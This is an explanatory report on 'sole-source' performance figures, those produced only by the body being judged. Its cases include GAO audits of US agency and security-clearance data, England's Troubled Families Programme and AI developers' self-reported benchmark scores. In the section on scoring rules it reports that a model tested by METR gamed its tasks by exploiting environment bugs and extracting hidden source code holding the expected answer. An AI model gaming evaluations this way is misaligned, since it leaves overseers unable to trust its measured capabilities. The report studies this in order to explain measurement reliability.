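# Sole-source performance data: when the body being judged is the only producer of its figures

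## What sole-source performance data are and how they come about

Governments, funders, regulators and customers often judge a programme by figures on its results, such as how many trainees found work, how long patients waited or how many accidents happened. Sole-source performance data are figures of this kind that only the people running the programme can produce. A training agency produces such data when it counts its own successful trainees and nobody else has the names needed to repeat the count. So did the English councils that reported how many families they had "turned around" under the Troubled Families Programme, and so does a company that tests its own artificial intelligence (AI) system before letting anyone outside use it. The figures may well be accurate, but the people who must base decisions on them have no other figures to compare them with.

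The producer of a performance figure is the unit that collects, defines and reports it. The judge is whoever uses the figure to make decisions about the producer, such as a legislature, funder, regulator, customer or the public. A second source is a measurement of the same thing by someone who does not answer to the producer.

### The three conditions

A figure is sole-source if it describes outcomes, the body accountable for those outcomes produces it, and nobody else measures the outcomes or currently could.

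An outcome is what happened to the people or things a programme served. For a training agency, the number of trainees in work six months later is an outcome, whereas the number of classes held describes only the agency's own activity. Some of those trainees would have found work anyway, so the agency's effect is only the part of the outcome that it caused. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, uses "effect" in this sense in its standards for government auditors, where it means the change in physical, social or economic conditions that an auditor can attribute to the programme. A second source helps to check the outcome but does little to establish the effect. If tax records confirmed that 600 of 1,000 trainees had jobs, the judge would know that the count was right but would still need to find out how similar people fared without the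 training.

The producer must also be the body that answers for the result. In 2014 and 2015, the US Department of Agriculture had a priority goal of reducing salmonella illnesses from the meat, poultry and processed egg products it regulates. According to GAO's *Managing for Results* (2015), the department took its count of illnesses from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a separate public-health agency that receives outbreak reports from state and local health agencies. The department acknowledged that data quality varies among the reporting agencies. The count may be rough, but it is not sole-source, because the department does not produce it. Whether a figure is sole-source depends on who produces it, regardless of its accuracy.

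The question of whether anyone else can measure the outcome needs the most care, because people often say that a figure has been "checked" without saying how. An audit examines the producer's records and methods, while a re-measurement starts from the outcome itself and uses none of those records. GAO's *Performance Plans* (1999) divides the examination of data into verification (checking whether they are complete, accurate and consistent) and validation (checking whether they are the right data for the measure). An agency can do much of both using only its own records.

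GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) shows how far an audit can check such figures. Federal agencies vet people who need access to classified information, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the process, collects statistics on it. GAO's auditors recalculated these statistics from the agencies' own case records and counted a statistic as accurate if their result matched it. They acknowledged that this would not reveal errors in the records themselves. If an agency had carried out 25 investigations but its records showed 10, the recalculation would also have produced 10. In January 2024 GAO had already suggested a deeper audit of clearance data, in which ODNI would trace a sample of records to or from source documents. That would catch clerical errors, but it would still rely largely on the agencies' own paperwork.

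### Neighbouring problems

Many self-reported figures are not sole-source data. A company that publishes the fuel consumption of a car it sells is reporting on itself, but any motoring magazine can buy the car and test it. Even if no magazine does, the risk of being caught gives the company some reason not to exaggerate.

When the producer commissions an evaluation, someone else does the measuring, but the producer picks and pays them and often decides what they may see. It also matters whether the producer commissioned new measurements or only a check of its existing figures. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research, hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers to check selected figures in its performance report for fiscal year 2000 and the process for compiling them. According to GAO's *Performance Reporting* (2002), the firm concluded that any errors would not be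 large enough to change a reader's view of whether NSF had met its goal. This audit was useful, and an unusual step for an agency, but it gave some assurance about the figures without adding a second source for any that had only one.

Conflict of interest is a broader idea than sole-source data. Every producer of a sole-source figure has a conflict of interest, since the figure affects its own funding or reputation, but most conflicts of interest leave the other party some way of checking. For example, a surgeon who earns a fee for each operation has an interest in recommending one, but the patient can ask a second surgeon. Under GAO's auditing standards, evidence from a knowledgeable, credible and unbiased third party is generally more reliable than evidence from the management of the body under audit, but an auditor checking a sole-source figure has no such third party to ask.

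Two well-known laws about targets are also easy to confuse with the sole-source problem. Goodhart's law comes from a speech the economist Charles Goodhart gave at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975; he called it a "throwaway remark", according to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*. It holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once an authority uses it to control something. Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart’s Law?*, stresses that this applies even to genuine regularities, because they can depend heavily on the institutions in place at the time of measurement. Open Risk Manual's *Goodhart’s Law* gives the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The psychologist Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, made a related claim about social programmes, now called Campbell's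 law. The more weight decision-makers put on a quantitative indicator, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process they wanted to monitor.

Both laws apply even to figures that the producer has no part in measuring. Suppose an outside board sets and marks a school's examinations. Teachers can drill pupils on the likely questions, and the board will correctly record higher marks although the pupils understand no more than before. A second examiner would arrive at the same marks, but a better examination would discourage the drilling. If the school marked its own papers and then shredded them, the doubt would come earlier, because nobody could tell whether the pupils had earned the marks unless a second examiner had also marked the papers. A better examination would not remove that doubt. A target that the producer also measures can have both problems.

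### Four hard cases

Police forces record crimes, and the public judges the forces partly by the total. Where a household survey also asks people whether they have been victims, it provides a second source for the offences it covers. Such a survey does not cover shoplifting, because the victims are shops. One published series can therefore contain both sole-source figures and figures with a second source, so it makes more sense to apply the definition to individual figures than to a whole body of statistics.

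A hospital's waiting list is harder to classify. The hospital is accountable for the waits, and its own booking system produces the figures. But each patient knows how long they waited, and the family doctor who referred them may have kept the date of the letter, so someone who could gather this information could measure the waits independently. A health ministry with access to referral records could do this but a local newspaper could not, so whether the figure is sole-source depends on who is judging the hospital. Even the ministry would have to decide whether a wait begins at the referral, at the first appointment, or when the hospital adds the patient to its list. If it chose a different starting point from the hospital's, the two figures would measure different things.

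The other two cases come from AI and require a few terms. An AI model is a computer program that acquired its abilities by training on large amounts of data, whereas an ordinary program follows rules written by programmers. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that reports the developer's own tests of that model.

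A developer's score for its own model on a public benchmark is sole-source if the developer has not released the model, because outsiders cannot run it even though the questions are public. The score seems more like a property of a product than an outcome such as a trainee finding work, but it plays the same part because customers and regulators use it to judge what the developer has made. If the developer has released the model, outsiders can run the benchmark themselves, and the score is merely self-reported. They may well get a different score, because results depend on the instructions, tools and number of attempts the tester gives the model, but the two scores can then be compared. A developer can stop its score from being sole-source by releasing the model or giving an outside tester access, provided that outsiders get the same model the developer tested.

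### Why only one body ends up measuring

Most of the routes to a sole-source figure are ordinary features of how organisations work, and none of them requires anyone to hide anything.

Sole-source data probably arise most often as a by-product of delivering a service. An office that pays benefits has to log when each claim arrives and leaves, and it can calculate the average processing time from that log at almost no extra cost. In 1999, GAO looked at six federal agencies and found that they had often built their data systems to meet the management needs of particular programmes, and that the operating units often collected the performance information directly. Outsiders had little reason to build a parallel log. One advantage of such data is that people who depend on a number every day are more likely to notice when it is wrong. The Environmental Protection Agency traced errors in some of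 its data to the fact that no operating unit was using them to manage its work.

A second measurement also costs money. Somebody has to draw a sample, find the people in it and question them, or send inspectors round. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates nuclear power plants, wrote in its report for fiscal year 2000, in a passage GAO reproduced, that the cost and effort of getting the best possible data may exceed what the data are worth. For a small programme this seems right. GAO likewise accepted that no data are perfect and that the necessary quality depends on the decisions at stake, but it noted that if the error in a figure is about as large as the change the programme is aiming for, nobody can tell improvement from error. The cost argument is awkward because the producer is often the one weighing cost against value, while much of the value of a check goes to the judge.

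Secrecy prevents the public from checking some outcomes. For example, people outside the government cannot read the files of applicants being vetted for access to classified material, which protects the applicants as well as the state. Firms have similar reasons to keep competitors away from unreleased products. These restrictions can be entirely legitimate, but they exclude most of the people who might have supplied a second figure. An auditor with official access can still get further than a journalist. GAO examined clearance data from seven agencies, including the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

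Expertise can also make a body the only source of its figures. Sometimes only the people who run a process know what an entry in its records means, which cases to leave out, or how to carry out the test. Even so, they may not be especially good at producing the figures. GAO noted that managers whose earlier work was awarding and managing grants or contracts may lack skill in using performance data. At the Department of Education, the inspector general, the department's own watchdog, interviewed 27 key staff about barriers to managing by results. One of the three barriers they named most often was a shortage of people qualified in information processing, evaluation and reporting.

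A figure may have only one source partly because its producer also wrote the definition and nobody else counts the same thing. ODNI defined the first stage of a security clearance as running from the day an applicant submits the form to the day the agency sends it to the investigators. This left out the time people spend filling in the form, typically 3 to 10 days, and the 2 to 5 days it takes to correct and resubmit it when the agency finds a mistake. According to GAO, as many as 15 days went unmeasured. An applicant who counted those days would have got a longer time than the official one, though both would have been correct by their own definitions. ODNI officials recognised the gap and wrote a new measure that includes the missing days, for use from fiscal year 2026.

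The same statistics contained an error that made agencies look faster than they were, and a misreading of the instructions would be enough to explain it. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95 percent of the federal government's background investigations. ODNI wanted average times for the fastest 90 percent of clearances. DCSA was supposed to exclude the 10 percent of cases with the longest total times, then use the remaining cases to calculate the averages for the whole process and for each stage. But it also excluded the slowest 10 percent separately for each stage, so its averages came from four different sets of cases.

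This can only push the stage averages down. For example, nine of ten applicants might take 20 days over the first stage and the tenth 110, but one of the nine might have the longest total time. ODNI's rule drops that person and keeps the slow starter, so the first-stage average is (8 × 20 + 110) / 9 = 30 days. DCSA's method drops the slow starter from the first-stage figures, so the average is 20. GAO found that ODNI had reported a first-stage average of 28 days for the General Services Administration when the correct figure was 36, and had reported that the Department of Defense met a goal for contractors that it had missed. DCSA had used its method since fiscal year 2020, and it affected the timeliness figures for 95 percent of clearances across the government. DCSA's officials agreed with GAO and changed the calculation from fiscal year 2025.

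When a body is the only producer of its figures, its staff may use improper practices that affect the data, though data can be sole-source without them. At the Veterans Benefits Administration, which processes disability claims, the inspector general concluded that the figures on processing time were too inaccurate to measure performance. GAO reported that senior managers then gave staff a list of unacceptable practices that were affecting the data and told them to stop.

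### How far US agencies check their own figures

GAO's reviews cover whether agencies examine their own data and publicly explain how. This is closely related to the share of government figures that have only one source, but the reviews do not establish that share.

In 2000, Congress required the head of each agency to assess the completeness and reliability of its performance data in the letter that accompanies the annual report. GAO read the first year's reports from 24 large agencies and found such an assessment in five letters: those of the Department of Energy, the Department of Labor, the Federal Emergency Management Agency, NSF and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The other 19 agencies discussed data quality at least to some degree elsewhere in their reports, and the Department of Veterans Affairs admitted that its data, though improved, were still not good enough.

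More troubling, none of the 24 agencies reported a material inadequacy in its data, although inspectors general had raised concerns about data quality at 11 of them. The Department of Labor, for instance, reported none, while its inspector general ranked the quality of its programme and cost data among the department's more serious challenges. None of the 11 agencies reconciled its own report with its inspector general's concerns. Staff at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that guides agencies on these reports, objected that a problem raised by an inspector general is not always a material inadequacy. GAO agreed but replied that the agencies should still have addressed the question.

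OMB also suggested a weak standard to agencies. They could call their data reliable if managers used them in the normal course of their duties and did not refuse or show marked reluctance to do so. This tests whether managers are comfortable with a number, and they can be comfortable with a wrong one, particularly if it is flattering. Four agencies stated that they had applied OMB's standards, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declared its data reliable on these grounds. The Department of Energy relied on self-assessment and did not explain what standards or methods it had used.

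In 2010 Congress went further and required agencies to explain, for each priority goal, how they verified and validated the data, where the data came from, how accurate they needed to be, what limitations they had and how the agency would compensate for them. In 2015 GAO looked for these explanations for 23 goals at six agencies and found complete ones for three goals, all at the Department of Homeland Security. All six agencies described in general terms how they managed data quality. GAO assessed only what the agencies had published, so the data for the other 20 goals may have been sound. It had chosen the agencies by how their managers answered a survey question about whether they had enough information on the validity of their data. Homeland Security came from the bottom third and NASA, which had no complete explanations, from the top third, so in this small group managers' confidence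 was a poor guide to what an agency explained to the public.

Disclosure did improve. GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2025) reports that all six agencies had carried out that review's recommendations, with Agriculture and Interior posting explanations of their data quality in 2022. The wider system for reporting results has been less steady since. GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2026) found that under the current administration OMB had made only minimal updates to Performance.gov, the government's central website for performance information. None of the four agencies GAO selected had fully implemented the annual progress reviews that Congress made compulsory in 2024.

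An agency can explain its checks well and still publish wrong numbers, so it is useful that GAO recalculated the figures in the clearance audit. It examined 305 statistics from seven agencies for one quarter of fiscal year 2024 and found 118 inaccurate and 73 incomplete, or 63 percent in all. More than half of the inaccurate ones were off by 50 percent or more. ODNI focuses particularly on timeliness, and 36 of the 42 statistics on it were wrong, 30 of them because of DCSA's averaging method. The method did not affect the other 12, but six of those were also wrong, each by less than 20 percent.

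These numbers do not give a rate for government as a whole. GAO did not select the seven agencies as a representative sample, although they report on over 90 percent of clearance holders, and it had already put the clearance process on its high-risk list in 2018. "Inaccurate" here means that a reported statistic did not match the one recalculated from case records, and the auditors could not always tell which, if either, was right. The audit is better evidence of how few checks there were to stop a wrong figure from being published. ODNI left accuracy to the agencies. Its data form stated that by submitting their data, agencies acknowledged them to be the most accurate available, but it did not require them to do anything to confirm this. Officials at most of the seven agencies could not identify the senior official ODNI had told them to put in charge of the submissions. In July 2026 GAO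 reported that ODNI had still not addressed the reliability of the data.

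## A full case: England's Troubled Families Programme

An agency's figures can match its records and still mislead the people who rely on them. The British government paid English councils to run the Troubled Families Programme, and the councils reported that they had "turned around" 99 percent of their families. An independent evaluation then found no consistent evidence that the programme had made any difference. Both results can be true because the councils counted outcomes without testing whether the programme had caused them.

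After riots in parts of England in 2011, the prime minister, David Cameron, promised £448 million to turn around the lives of 120,000 families. He said these families had cost the state £9 billion in the previous year, or about £75,000 each. The Department for Communities and Local Government launched the programme in April 2012, and its first phase ran until 2015.

### The rules

Officials used a 2005 survey to estimate that 120,000 families had five of seven disadvantages, such as poor housing, a low income or no parent in work. But they gave councils different criteria for finding the families. *The Troubled Families Programme (England)* (Bate and Bellis, 2019), a briefing for Parliament, lists three national criteria: a child had a proven offence in the past 12 months or the household had faced action over antisocial behaviour; a child was persistently truant or excluded from school;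 and an adult was claiming out-of-work benefits. Families that met all three entered the programme automatically. Those that met two could enter if they also met a criterion the council had set, often domestic abuse, child protection, drug or alcohol misuse, or mental illness.

A council could count a family as turned around in either of two ways. The first was for the family to meet whichever school and crime conditions were relevant to it. Over the last three terms, each child had to have fewer than three fixed-term exclusions and less than 15 percent unauthorised absence. Over the last six months, antisocial behaviour in the family had to have fallen by 60 percent and offending by its children by at least 33 percent. The second way was for one adult to move off benefits into continuous employment. A family could therefore count even if its children still missed school or no adult worked,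 as long as it qualified the other way.

A family could meet some of these conditions simply because time passed. It might qualify partly because one child had committed a single offence, and if that child did not offend again for six months, the family's youth offending would have fallen by 100 percent.

The department estimated that intensive work with a family cost about £10,000 and offered councils 40 percent of that, or up to £4,000 per family. It paid part as an upfront fee and the rest on results. The share paid on results rose from 20 percent in the first year to 40 percent in the second and 60 percent in the third, so the payment that depended on declaring a success rose from £800 to £2,400. The amount that depended on success may have been larger, because *National Evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme* (Bewley, George and colleagues, 2016) reports that councils received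 even the upfront fee only for families that counted as successes. To allow for families that would have improved anyway, the department assumed that existing services would have turned around one eligible family in six, and paid for only five in every six.

### The 99 percent and the £1.2 billion

Each council's own Troubled Families team declared its results. By May 2015 the councils had declared 116,654 of 117,910 families turned around. Of the 152 councils, 132 reported a success rate of 100 percent, and only Cornwall and Lancashire reported less than 90 percent. Councils claimed 104,733 of the successes under the school and crime conditions and 11,921 through work.

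The economist Jonathan Portes doubted that even North Korea's statistical office would have had the cheek to publish such figures. The department had told Manchester that it had 2,385 troubled families, and Manchester reported finding and turning around exactly that many. Part of the explanation is that 117,910 was a target, which the department had divided among councils according to their population and deprivation. Dame Louise Casey, who had directed the programme, later told the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee that councils had worked with more families than this to meet their targets, though she did not think it was "masses more". The department did not pay for the extra families.

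The published 99 percent therefore measured how much of their targets councils had filled. Suppose a council had a target of 1,000 families, worked with 1,300 and succeeded with 1,000. It would report 100 percent, although it had succeeded with only 77 percent of the families it worked with.

The department spot-checked the declarations. These checks could catch a council that claimed for a child who was still missing too much school, or for a parent who had never left benefits. They would not show how many families a council had tried and failed to help, because it made no claim for those. They also could not show whether a family slipped back after the council had claimed for it. Even checking every claim would not have shown whether the family would have met the criteria without the programme.

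Stephen Crossley of the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies was concerned that councils were matching databases to justify claims for improvements that families had made themselves or that had other causes. The MP Lyn Brown argued that many of the families had never engaged with the programme. A council could have made an accurate claim about such a family and passed a spot check.

The savings figure had a weaker basis. In March 2015, when the count stood at just over 105,000 families, the department announced that the programme had saved an estimated £1.2 billion. It had extrapolated this from data for seven councils. According to the fact-checker Full Fact, whose analysis Bate and Bellis quote, the figure left out the cost of the programme itself. Most of the seven councils had saved about £6,000 to £10,000 per family, but Salford had saved £18,000 and Staffordshire £49,000. £1.2 billion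 over 105,000 families is about £11,400 each, more than most of the seven had found. The department thought its estimate was low because it left out some savings. Full Fact replied that spending might have risen on the services for which councils had no data.

The communities secretary, Eric Pickles, and his opposition counterpart, Hilary Benn, welcomed the programme's results in the Commons that month. Pickles conceded that measuring savings was "notoriously difficult territory" and said an independent audit was on its way.

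### The evaluation using national records

In January 2013 the department had commissioned a consortium led by the research company Ecorys to evaluate the programme. Bewley and colleagues, at the National Institute of Economic and Social Research, carried out the part that used national records. They still needed councils to tell them which families had taken part and when, but they took the outcomes from elsewhere: benefit claims and jobs from the Department for Work and Pensions, cautions and convictions from the Police National Computer, and school absence and social care from the Department for Education.

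These records did not exactly match the payment rules. Police records, for instance, omit antisocial behaviour that did not lead to a caution or conviction. The study therefore did not recount the 116,654 families. It tested whether families in the programme did better than similar families outside it.

Fifty-six councils supplied usable data. The final sample contained 24,794 families that had joined the programme and 10,237 that had not joined by the end of October 2014. The researchers had asked for families that met at least two of the national criteria, so many in the comparison group fell just short of qualifying.

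Because the two groups differed from the start, the researchers used propensity score matching. They estimated how likely each person was to be in the programme, given their age, family size, past benefit claims, jobs, convictions and similar facts. They then compared participants with non-participants whose estimated likelihood was about the same. Non-participants had no starting date, so the researchers assigned them one at random and followed both groups from their starting dates. Matching can remove differences that appear in the records, but people may also differ in ways the records don't cover.

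The main estimates were as follows. Differences are in percentage points, and some do not match the other columns exactly because of rounding.

| Outcome | Programme | Matched comparison | Difference (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults on out-of-work benefits after 12 months | 46.3% | 46.5% | −0.3 (−2.1 to 1.5) |
| Adults on out-of-work benefits after 18 months | 45.3% | 45.3% | 0.0 (−2.5 to 2.5) |
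| Adults in work after 12 months | 38.0% | 39.5% | −1.5 (−3.7 to 0.7) |
| Adults in work after 18 months | 40.7% | 43.6% | −2.9 (−5.9 to 0.1) |
| School time missed, three terms after the start | 9.6% | 9.9% | −0.3 (−1.2 to 0.7) |
| Children in care after 12 months | 3.1% | 4.8% | −1.7 (−2.6 to −0.7) |
| Adults with a caution or conviction for an offence in months 7–12 | 4.8% | 4.0% | 0.8 (0.0 to 1.6) |
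| Adults with a caution or conviction for an offence in months 7–18 | 8.7% | 7.8% | 1.0 (−0.4 to 2.4) |
| Children with a caution or conviction for an offence in months 7–12 | 3.5% | 2.6% | 0.9 (0.3 to 1.5) |
| Children with a caution or conviction for an offence in months 7–18 | 5.8% | 5.7% | 0.1 (−1.0 to 1.2) |

The researchers considered the results on benefits and work the most reliable. The 12-month benefit estimate covers 25,515 adults and the employment estimate 19,459, enough to detect fairly small effects. Councils reported that about one family in ten had moved into steady work, and the programme families in the sample had about 1.5 adults each. If the programme had caused all those moves and the jobs had lasted, employment among its adults should have been roughly 7 percentage points higher than in the comparison group. Some of the moves will have come too late for the study to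 record, but its intervals rule out a gain of even 1 point at either date.

A few of the other estimates were statistically significant, some favourable to the programme and some unfavourable. The researchers had tested several hundred hypotheses, so they expected some results to look significant by chance and gave weight only to those that held up under different methods. The apparent increase in offending faded when they extended the period by six months. The apparent fall in the number of children in care disappeared when they looked only at areas where families had joined in no particular order of need. In those areas, 2.8 percent of children in the programme were in care, compared with 3.1 percent of those outside it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

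School attendance is the most likely exception. When the researchers widened the comparison group in some analyses to include families that joined the programme later, 20.0 percent of programme children missed at least 15 percent of school, against 22.5 percent of comparison children. In areas where families had joined in no particular order, the figures were 19.3 and 22.3 percent. However, the researchers had observed some of the late joiners shortly before they entered the programme, when their lives were probably getting worse, which would make the programme look more effective than it was. The programme may have improved attendance modestly, but the study's evidence is inconclusive.

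The researchers also ran a waiting-list analysis. They compared families that started early with families that had yet to start, and tracked how quickly people in each group left a given state, such as being on benefits. They again found no significant effect on benefits, work, child welfare or offending. They trusted this method less because the groups already differed when the early families had only just begun the programme.

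Bewley and colleagues acknowledged problems with their data and wrote that their results alone were not conclusive evidence that the programme had no impact. Councils had volunteered for the study, and many supplied data on only some of their families. About 15 percent of the people on the councils' lists had no recorded date of birth, which made it harder to find them in national records. The researchers assumed that anyone they could not find in the employment records was not working. Good results in some areas might also have cancelled out bad results in others. The researchers could not estimate effects on exclusions or exam results.

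The researchers argued that errors in the data would not bias the results if they were equally common in both groups. This claim is slightly too strong, because some families may have been recorded in the wrong group. If a fifth of the comparison families had really been in the programme, a true effect of 5 points would have appeared as 4. Such errors could hide a small effect on benefits or jobs, but are unlikely to hide a large one.

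Portes, one of the study's four authors, had mocked the councils' figures in March 2015, so a sceptic might also object to his role. But two outside academics reviewed the work, and another team in the consortium reached much the same conclusion from different data.

### The survey

The other team interviewed families in ten council areas in 2014. Purdon and Bryson (2016), in *Evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme*, compared 495 families that had joined the programme about nine months earlier with 314 that had just joined or were about to, after matching the groups by background. Someone was in work in 38 percent of the programme households and 37 percent of the others. The groups did not differ significantly in school attendance, trouble with the police, health, drug use or domestic abuse.

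The families did differ in how they felt. In the programme group, 68 percent of the main carers were confident that their worst problems were behind them, against 52 percent in the comparison group. More of them also felt in control, and 69 percent said they were managing well financially, against 59 percent. Yet the two groups were equally likely to have kept up with their bills. Interviewers had just asked the programme families a series of questions about their key worker, the person who coordinated their help, and Purdon and Bryson acknowledge that this may have influenced the answers about confidence.

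Families spoke warmly of these workers, and 86 percent of those who remembered theirs had found the worker helpful. Of the families that received help with getting on better together, 81 percent reported an improvement, and 95 percent of those credited the key worker. But 58 percent of carers in the programme reported none of the kinds of abuse or conflict listed in the survey in the previous three months, compared with 61 percent in the comparison group. People can judge whether their lives have improved, but they cannot observe what would have happened without the help.

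The survey may have come too early, because about 70 percent of the programme families were still receiving support when they were interviewed. It was also much smaller than the study of national records. In the survey, 70 percent of the programme's children had attended school at least 85 percent of the time, against 65 percent of the others, but the sample was too small to distinguish that gap from chance. The comparison group probably favoured the programme, because it left out families that had been eligible nine months earlier but had since improved enough to stop qualifying. Purdon and Bryson assumed there were few such families.

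### The parliamentary inquiry and the replies

The government planned to publish the evaluation in late 2015 but did not release it until 17 October 2016. In August 2016 the BBC's *Newsnight* reported that the evaluation had been ready since the previous autumn and suggested that the government had held it back because the findings were disappointing. The government denied this. In its report that December, the Public Accounts Committee strongly criticised the delay. It also called the phrase "turned around" misleading, because the measures were short-term and nobody could expect families with such serious problems to be transformed within months. The government replied that it had already replaced the phrase with "significant and sustained progress" for the programme's second phase.

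The government largely conceded the point about savings. It published a new estimate, based on information from 67 councils, that spending on services had fallen by about £7,050 per family per year. But it acknowledged that national trends, other government programmes or a "natural de-escalation of issues" might explain the fall. Two days after the evaluation came out, the department's most senior official, Melanie Dawes, told the committee that it was "certainly not claiming any definitive cost savings".

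The consortium's final report noted, however, that its findings did not necessarily contradict the councils' figure of 99 percent. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 families in a programme meet the criteria. If 300 of 1,000 similar families outside it also meet them, the programme has turned around 690. If 980 do, it has turned around 10. The count is 990 in both cases, so even an accurate count does not show how many families the programme turned around. The evaluators criticised the payment system for the same reason. Apart from limited safeguards, it paid councils for results without requiring them to show that the programme had caused those results.

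### The second phase

The government launched a second phase in 2015, with £920 million to help another 400,000 families by 2020. After criticism of the first evaluation, it committed to a more robust one, with a comparison group and a technical advisory group. The results published in March 2019 were better. In the programme group, 1.7 percent of children were in care, against 2.5 percent in the comparison group. Bate and Bellis report that convictions and custodial sentences also fell relative to the comparison group. On employment, health, school attendance and the number of children officially classed as "in need", the evidence was mixed, showed little change or was not yet available.

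The difference in care is about one child in 125, but care is so expensive that even a small reduction can save a lot of money. The government's 2019 cost-benefit analysis found that the programme benefited taxpayers, mainly through fewer children in care and less youth offending. That conclusion depends heavily on how closely the comparison families resembled those in the programme. In the first phase, the main analysis also found fewer children in care, but the difference disappeared once the researchers compared more similar families.

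## How figures are distorted when only their subject produces them

English councils reached their 99 percent mostly by applying rules the government had written for them. Many misleading figures come from choices like these, which the producer could defend in public. A producer can shift a figure by choosing the definition, the cases it counts or the scoring rule. It can also try several times and publish the best result, file cases wrongly, or make entries up. These methods are listed roughly from innocent to fraudulent. A target makes all of them more tempting, as Goodhart's law would predict, but the milder ones also happen without a target.

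### The definition

In 2013 the director of the Phoenix VA Health Care System, which treats military veterans in Arizona and is part of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), set a goal that every primary care doctor's third-next available appointment should be no more than seven days away. Private clinics often use this measure because the first two openings may only reflect recent cancellations. The average for new patients fell from 231 days in October 2012 to about 12 in August 2013, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014).

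In that same August, about 1,200 veterans were on a waiting list for an appointment. The measure shows how soon a doctor has an opening, so people on the list do not affect it until they are booked. The average fell from 111 days to 18 in early 2013. Some of the improvement was real, since the hospital had cancelled new patients' bookings more than 90 days away and offered them earlier ones. But at the same time, clinics were moving new patients onto the list and clerks were holding back requests instead of booking them. Doctors could also keep the number low by leaving slots empty, and one manager noticed that a doctor was not using most of his 8 a.m. slots.

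An outsider can spot a weak definition by reading it, if the producer publishes it in full, including the events that start and stop the clock. To find out how much the weakness affects the figures, the outsider also needs a count under a better definition. If the producer changes the definition partway through a series, it should publish figures under both definitions for an overlapping period. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the figures changed because of the service or the new definition.

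### Who is counted

Average waits usually cover only patients who have been seen. If nine patients wait 10 days each and a tenth patient is still waiting after 200 days, the average completed wait is 10 days. The inspector general's samples in Phoenix also covered only completed appointments, so even the corrected figures may have understated the hospital's waits.

AI developers make similar choices about which tasks to count. The SWE-bench Verified benchmark has 500 tasks that require a model to fix problems in real software. Anthropic tested its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model on 489 of them, and OpenAI reported results on 477 from its o3-mini model onwards. A developer can have a good reason to leave tasks out, such as when they do not run properly on its computers. But if a model solves 70 percent of the 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8 percent, if it would fail all 23 missing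 tasks, to 71.4 percent, if it would solve them all. A difference of that size could reverse the order of two close competitors.

To check whether cases have been left out, an outsider needs a list of every eligible case, with a result or a reason for exclusion beside each. Councils' claims under the Troubled Families programme did not provide this, because they listed only successes.

### The scoring rule

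Even when everyone agrees on the tasks and on what happened in each attempt, the scoring rule can greatly change the result. For example, METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its result under three different rules. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time.

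In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
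|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

The highest of the three estimates is about 24 times the lowest, although all come from the same attempts. The gap is large partly because the estimates depend heavily on a few long tasks. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the most informative tasks.

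Counting cheating as failure makes sense because the model did not do the task. Discarding the attempts also makes sense because the model might have been able to succeed honestly. Counting them as successes is harder to justify, but a tester that relied on an automatic scorer and never looked for cheating would do so without consciously choosing to. METR did not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

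The conditions of a test can also change from one release to the next. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet three tools for SWE-bench Verified, including one for planning. For Claude 4 it removed the planning tool, ran all 500 tasks and turned off "reasoning", in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. It seems to have kept this set-up until Claude Opus 4.5, whose score was an average of five trials. For Claude Opus 4.6 it turned reasoning on and averaged 25 trials. For Claude Opus 4.7 it went back to five trials but set reasoning effort to the maximum.

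Averaging 25 trials instead of five reduces the random error by a factor of about 2.2 but does not bias the score. Extra reasoning can raise the score, so an increase between releases may reflect both a better model and more favorable test conditions. Anthropic disclosed these settings, and a developer may reasonably want to show what its newest model can do under good conditions. To separate the two effects, the developer would need to rerun the older model under the new conditions.

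To check a score, an outsider therefore needs the exact settings and the record of each attempt, so they can apply a different scoring rule. It also helps if the tester commits to a rule before seeing any results. METR's standard method gave the lowest of its three estimates, but a tester without one could choose whichever rule gave the answer it preferred.

### Publishing the best of several tries

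A developer that follows a fixed rule every time can also get an inflated score by testing several versions and publishing only the best result. Suppose it has k equally good versions of a model, and each score equals the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Let Φ(x) be the probability that one noise term, measured in standard deviations, is below x. The probability that all k are below x is Φ(x)^k. Differentiating this gives the density of the largest term, k·Φ(x)^(k−1)·φ(x), where φ is the standard normal density. The mean of this distribution is the expected inflation, which the table gives in standard deviations and in points for two levels of noise.

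| Versions tested | Expected inflation of the best score | If σ is 5 points | If σ is 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 6 | 12 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 8 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00σ | 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 11 | 22 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few tries. Going from 10 versions to 27 adds less than half a standard deviation.

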